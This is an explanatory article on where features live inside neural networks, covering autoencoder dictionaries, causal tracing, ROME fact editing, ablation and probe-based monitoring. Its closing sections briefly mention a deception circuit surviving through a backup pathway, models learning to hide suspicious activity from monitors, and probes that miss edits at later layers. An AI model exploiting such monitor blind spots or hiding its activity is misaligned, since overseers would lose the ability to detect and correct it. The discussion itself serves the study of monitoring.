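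Leask and colleagues found signs of this by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary. It represented each direction using about four of its own 2,304 entries. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of the parts picked the right direction from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. But the second autoencoder explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so the parts do not fully account for them.

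These results make it hard to treat dictionary entries as places. Einstein has his own direction in a large dictionary but may be only a combination of several other directions in a small one. Both dictionaries describe the same activations in the same trained network, so the difference comes from the dictionary size the researcher chose. Einstein's vectors lie in the same region of activation space either way, but whether that region counts as one place or the meeting point of several depends on the dictionary.

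### Dictionaries from different starting weights

A dictionary can change even when its size does not. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, with the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. Each autoencoder had 16,384 entries and could use 64 at a time. For every entry in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained an entry with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7.

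About 52 per cent of the entries were stable, recurring in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, recurring in at most 5 per cent. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable entries for every stable one, because the unstable entries were active less often. Removing the stable entries still had a much larger effect on both the rebuilt activations and the language model's predictions. Unstable entries were more likely to respond to fragments of words, punctuation or capital letters.

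The threshold of 0.7 is a loose test of sameness. In network B, the direction for number has a similarity of 0.71 to each unit's axis, so it would count as matching either unit. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, unrelated directions are usually almost perpendicular, so a match at 0.7 is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But it shows only that two runs found roughly the same direction, which doesn't establish an exact location.

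The directions of the unstable entries lay in a subspace, a region spanned by a limited set of directions, as a plane is spanned by two. The subspace from one run also fitted the unstable entries of other runs well. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that several features share a small subspace that many sets of directions describe about equally well, so each run produces a different set. To test this, they constructed 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions and put 20 of them in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but a direction from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

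In such a case, the plane is a better candidate for a place than any direction in it. Subspace interventions, such as distributed alignment search, already work with groups of directions. But the unstable directions in GPT-2 had an effective dimension of about 60 per cent of the whole space (compared with about 80 per cent for the stable ones), so saying that a feature lies in their subspace hardly locates it. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that shared subspaces may not explain every unstable entry.

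Some of the instability comes from the design of the autoencoder. The main experiment used a design that keeps a fixed number of the strongest entries, while an alternative design learns a separate threshold for each entry. When both designs explained 90.2 per cent of the variance in the activations, 11.8 per cent of the entries were unstable in the main design and 3.8 per cent in the alternative. More training helped only up to a point, and about 8 per cent of the entries in the main design were still unstable after training on 10 billion words and word fragments.

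In a control with a randomly initialised GPT-2, dictionaries had few entries that recurred across runs, as one would expect if there were little to find. But automatically written descriptions of the entries could still score well. This suggests that a plausible description is weak evidence that an entry corresponds to a location in the network, and that recurrence is still worth checking because it is better evidence.

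### Natural joints or several good decompositions

Some researchers hope that better methods will identify one correct set of parts in a network. Lee Sharkey and colleagues (2025) describe the aim as "carving neural networks at their joints". If networks have such natural divisions, differences between dictionaries of different sizes or from different runs are errors, and a where-question about a feature has one right answer that current tools only approximate.

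*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* challenges the assumption that a network has a single true decomposition. As a dictionary of features grows, a broad entry often splits into several narrower ones, and researchers tend to treat this as a problem because they make that assumption. Biologists do not usually expect a single decomposition. They study organs, cells and molecules, and an activity that counts as simple at one level has its own mechanism at the next. On this view, called explanatory pluralism, a decomposition is good if it helps people understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene, and different purposes may call for different decompositions. An entry for "blue square" might be best for monitoring a network for blue squares, while separate entries for the colour and the shape might be better for predicting how the network will handle a new combination.

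Pluralism fits the evidence about dictionary size better than the evidence about starting weights. A broad entry and the narrower ones it splits into can both be correct, just as Paris is in both "Europe" and "France". But two runs with the same settings and different starting weights share a purpose and level of detail, so neither can explain why one run finds an entry and the other does not. Hu and colleagues take such cases as a reason to look for stability elsewhere, for example in subspaces or in algorithms that stay the same while the components carrying them out change.

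Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, take a position between the two. They argue that the basic units of computation are "functional, not architectural", since one computation can extend over several layers and designers can often trade depth for width. They require an explanation to be accurate enough for someone to reconstruct what each part does, to within a chosen tolerance, and among the explanations that pass, they prefer the one with the shortest description. For network B, that would favour the directions for number and tense over the two units, because each direction can be described in one line, while describing each unit requires explaining how it mixes two features.

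This standard favours a different dictionary for the coloured shapes than the sparsity penalty does. Naming one of three colours and one of three shapes takes 2 × log₂ 3, or about 3.2 bits. Naming one of nine combinations also takes log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. Since the descriptions of individual objects are equally long, the standard favours the dictionary with six entries, which is shorter. If blue squares were far more common than other objects, however, adding an entry for them could shorten the total description, so the best decomposition would depend on the data. Gauderis and colleagues also accept that the quality of an explanation depends on the goals and abilities of the person using it, which allows for more than one answer.

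None of these positions implies that every direction is a place. A direction can encode a feature perfectly and have no role in the network's normal computation, as in the example where swapping values activated an idle unit. A pluralist can reject that direction as firmly as someone who believes in natural joints, because calling it the feature's place would misdescribe how the network produces the verb.

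## What knowing the location is good for

How precise a location has to be depends on its use. Zednik gives several practical reasons for asking where-questions. An engineer may want to replace a hardware component to make a system faster or more efficient. After a fatal accident with a self-driving car, investigators may need the data the system was processing just before the crash, even if the system no longer runs. People may want to know which country's law applies to the data a system holds about them, and regulators may have to enforce limits on exporting such data.

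### Hardware uses and architectural uses

Replacing hardware and settling which law applies require knowing the hardware location. Recovering data requires knowing both the hardware location and the location in the network's architecture. Changing how a network behaves on ordinary hardware requires knowing only the architectural location.

| Purpose | Hardware place | Architectural place |
|---|---|---|
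| Replace a slow or faulty chip | The chip | None |
| Find out which law applies | The country where the machines are | None |
| Recover data after a crash | The memory that held the activations | The layer, and the order of its units |
| Change one behaviour of a trained network | None, on ordinary hardware | The parts to change |

For the legal question, "somewhere within the system as a whole" is a complete answer if all the machines are in one country. The crash investigators need a more specific answer. Once they find the right memory chip, they have a long list of numbers and need the network's description to work out which numbers belong to which layer. They then have to find out what the activations represented, for example whether the car had detected a pedestrian. They could do this by applying a probe, trained on an identical, working network, to the whole layer, even if nobody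 knows which units detect pedestrians.

Knowing a representation's precise location in the architecture seems most useful for changing a network's behaviour. Zednik argues that engineers who know which structure realises a state can influence the system by replacing or removing that structure. The tree units in *GAN Dissection* and the altered LSTM both fit this idea. Research on editing facts in language models has directly tested the natural inference that one has to find a representation before one can change it.

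### Tracing a fact through a transformer

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues asked where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-weight transformer, stores facts such as the Space Needle's location. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt like "The Space Needle is in downtown".

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers record all its activation vectors.
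2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the word vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model usually fails to answer "Seattle".
3. In the restoration run, they add the noise again but put back one clean vector, at one word position and one layer, and let the model finish.

The effect of that vector is

effect = P(Seattle, one vector restored) − P(Seattle, corrupted)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), which later tested the method, gives an example in which noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring a vector raised the probability to 0.401, that vector's effect would be 0.4.

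Across 1,000 facts, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last word or word fragment of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring the output of the multi-layer perceptrons at this position recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that perceptrons in the middle layers retrieve stored information about a subject when the model processes the end of its name, and that attention in higher layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt.

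### Writing a new fact into a layer

Meng and colleagues tested this account by changing the weights. They treated the second table of weights in a perceptron, W, as a memory in which each key k retrieves a value, Wk. The key is the pattern of activity that the subject's name produces inside the perceptron. Their method, rank-one model editing (ROME), searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" and then stores it under the Space Needle's key, k\*:

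new W = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying the new table by k\* gives exactly v\*. The table C describes how the keys for other text overlap, and using it limits how much the edit changes other facts. Suppose the Space Needle's key is (1, 0) and the Eiffel Tower's is (0.6, 0.8). Without C, the edit would shift the Eiffel Tower's value by 0.6 times as much as the Space Needle's. With C computed from these two keys, C⁻¹k\* is (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to (0.6, 0.8), so the Eiffel Tower's value doesn't change. When there are more keys than dimensions, C can reduce this interference but not remove it.

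"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested ROME on false statements to which the model initially assigned a low probability. The table shows how often GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the original one after the edit, how often it did so when the prompt was reworded, and how often it still gave the correct answer a higher probability for similar subjects.

| Method | New answer (%) | Reworded prompt (%) | Similar subjects (%) |
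|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary training of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

After ROME changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, but it still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy. Edits generalised best at the end of the subject's name and in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18. These locations matched the causal tracing results, which Meng and colleagues took as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts. However, they compared averages over many facts, and these can match even if tracing one fact doesn't help anyone edit it.

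### Editing a fact where it is not stored

Hase and colleagues made the comparison fact by fact. If tracing is a good guide to editing, an edit at layer 6 should work better for facts that tracing locates there. They took 652 facts known to GPT-J, a transformer with 6 billion weights, and tried ROME at nine of its 28 layers. If P is the probability of the new, false answer, the success of an edit is

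rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

At layer 6, the correlation between the rewrite score and the tracing effect was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to 0. Tracing located many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range usually edited, yet edits within that range worked for these facts too. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in rewrite scores. Tracing effects explained 1.6 per cent, and adding them to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8 per cent.

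These figures probably exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the layer's effect may come from failures at the last one. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, yet it added at most 3.2 percentage points. Its contribution was most consistent when the goal was to make the model answer correctly despite noise in the subject's name, which is almost the situation that tracing creates.

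An edit may work in the wrong place because every layer adds its output to the same residual stream. Suppose the model answers "Seattle" when a certain sum is positive and "Paris" when it is negative, and the perceptron in layer 17 contributes 2 while the other layers contribute nothing. If an edit makes layer 6 contribute −3, the sum becomes −1 and the model answers "Paris", even though layer 17 still contributes 2. Hase and colleagues propose an explanation of this sort, in which many layers could store a fact but only some happen to. They still find it puzzling, because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it, so it should matter where information enters.

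"Does Localization Inform Editing?" concludes that tracing where a model carries a fact is a different problem from finding where an edit would best change its output. The paper still credits tracing with drawing attention to the end of the subject's name, where editing with ROME works better on average than at other words. This rough location helped with editing, but locating each fact more exactly did not.

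### Newer results on where to edit

*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that the same layer is best for editing most facts, and that existing ways of choosing layers fail to find it. This fits the GPT-J result, since it suggests that the best layer depends mainly on the model and the editing method, and much less on the fact. The paper's method selects a layer by using gradients to estimate how much a change at each one would help, without first locating the fact.

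*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, and finds that the relationship between localisation and editing success varies between them. In one model, Dream, different localisation methods agreed closely with one another, but their rank correlation with editing success was only 0.33. Localisation scores fell after the early-to-middle layers, whereas edits still worked well over a much wider range of layers.

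*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) is more favourable to tracing. In a version of Gemma 3, which handles images and text, editing the layers chosen by causal tracing worked better than editing the last three layers on four of five measures. Three of these gains were under half a point, and the fourth, on a test of generalisation, was from 70.90 to 75.01. But the last three layers are a weak comparison. Showing that tracing is worth the effort would require comparing it with the best fixed choice of layers, which did better than tracing in GPT-J.

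### Successful edits at random places

Researchers also often edit a suspected location and, if the behaviour changes, take this as evidence that they have found the right place. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this argument on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads. They trained a probe on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. Shifting these heads' activations towards the average for true answers made the model more truthful and worked significantly better than doing the same to 16 random heads.

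This result may be weaker evidence for the location than it seems. The shift and the choice of heads used the same activations, so heads with poor probes may have received poor shifts. Wang and Veitch therefore used training to find the best edit for each set of heads. With these edits, the 16 selected heads did about as well as training all the heads, and random sets often did just as well. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five were each enough to get the same result, and none of the five had an accurate probe.

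This is one behaviour in one fairly old model, but five separate places can't each be the only location of truthfulness. The result undermines some causal tests more than others. A trained edit can send later layers a signal that a head never normally sends, much as swapping along the wrong direction activated an idle unit. Ablating unit 776 in the LSTM only removed what that unit normally contributes, so the ablation is better evidence of the unit's role.

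Developers can also choose a location in advance instead of searching for it. Barez and colleagues describe gradient routing, a training method from 2024 that lets examples of a chosen concept change only designated weights. The computation for that concept then develops in a known region, which developers can later switch off.

### How later components hide a loss

Ablation has problems of its own. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rushing and Nanda, which found that when researchers ablate attention heads, later components partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies with the input. Here is an invented example with two heads, in which the backup head contributes only when the main head's signal is missing:

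| Ablated | Main head | Backup head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Main head | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Backup head | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating the main head lowers the total by only 1, although that head normally contributes all of it. Ablating only the backup head doesn't change the total, so a researcher who tests heads one at a time would underestimate the main head and miss the backup. This makes it hard to apply the rule that a feature-detector must affect the output, since a small effect can mean either that a head has a small role or that it has a good backup.

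Zebra finches need time to recover their song after permanent damage to a brain region, so suddenly silencing the region exaggerates its role. A neural network compensates for a disabled part within a single run, without any change to its weights, so even a measurement taken immediately can understate the part's role.

Disabling one location may not remove a behaviour permanently, because other parts of the network can compensate. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical safety report which concludes that developers have removed a model's circuit for deception, when a backup pathway has taken over. After disabling a location, an engineer would have to test for the behaviour again on many kinds of input.

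### Algorithms that outlast their components

A location can also go out of date. Hu and colleagues cite 2024 work by Tigges and colleagues and by Merullo and colleagues as evidence that a circuit's algorithm stays fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes even when the components that implement it change. Consistent with this, a different attention head became the most important one for verb agreement in pythia-1b while accuracy hardly changed.

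In the LSTM studies, knowing that unit 776 stores the plural doesn't help someone whose copy was trained from different starting weights. An answer to the how-question gives that person something to search for: a few units that store the subject's number and block input from later nouns until the verb. In the fact-editing studies, the layer used for editing also differs between models. Edits generalised best at layer 18 in GPT-2 XL, while ROME's default in GPT-J is layer 6. The account of perceptrons recalling facts at the end of the subject's name applies to both models.

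So an answer to a how-question may generalise even when an answer to a where-question does not, but there are exceptions. According to Barez and colleagues, components can take on new functions during training, as when heads that continue repeated sequences develop into heads that help a model infer a task from examples. An ability can also disappear. In some artificial tasks, networks learned to pick up patterns from the input text but later relied on what they had memorised.

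How-answers are also hard to get right. Barez and colleagues describe three successive accounts of how small networks learn to combine the elements of mathematical groups. The first appeared in 2023. A 2024 study found it incomplete and gave a second, and a 2025 study found both incomplete and proposed a broader one. Establishing an algorithm can take years, while ablating a unit takes a single experiment. If people apply a mistaken how-answer to many networks, it will mislead them about all of those networks.

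### Monitoring a feature without naming a unit

Some tasks don't require knowing the network's algorithm or the precise location of a representation. For example, a company may want to know whether its language model is processing a request made with malicious intent. Barez and colleagues list linear probes on a layer among the methods for this, and describe probes as promising for monitoring at scale. The company would train a probe on each of several layers and keep the one that does best on new examples. While the model is in use, the probe flags a request when its weighted sum passes a threshold. For a layer with 4,096 units, computing the sum takes 4,096 multiplications, compared with billions for the model itself.

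The probe works without anyone knowing which units carry the feature, and it works just as well if no single unit detects the feature, as in the two-unit network B. It can even succeed if the model doesn't use the information, as long as the activations continue to vary with the feature. The requirements for removing a feature are much stricter, since amnesic probing has to show that the removal changes the output and leaves other information intact.

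The probe's errors matter more here than its location. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a probe catches 95 per cent of these but raises a false alarm for 1 per cent of the rest. In a million requests, it would flag 95 of the 100 malicious ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. Barez and colleagues mention false alarms as a problem for monitoring, along with the possibility that models learn to hide suspicious activity.

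Wang and Veitch raise a different difficulty. If changes at many unrelated places can alter a behaviour, a monitor that reads only one of them may miss a change at another. For example, a probe on layer 10 can't detect an edit to layer 20, because layer 10 runs first. Probing several layers would reduce this risk, and it still wouldn't require anyone to identify a specific unit.
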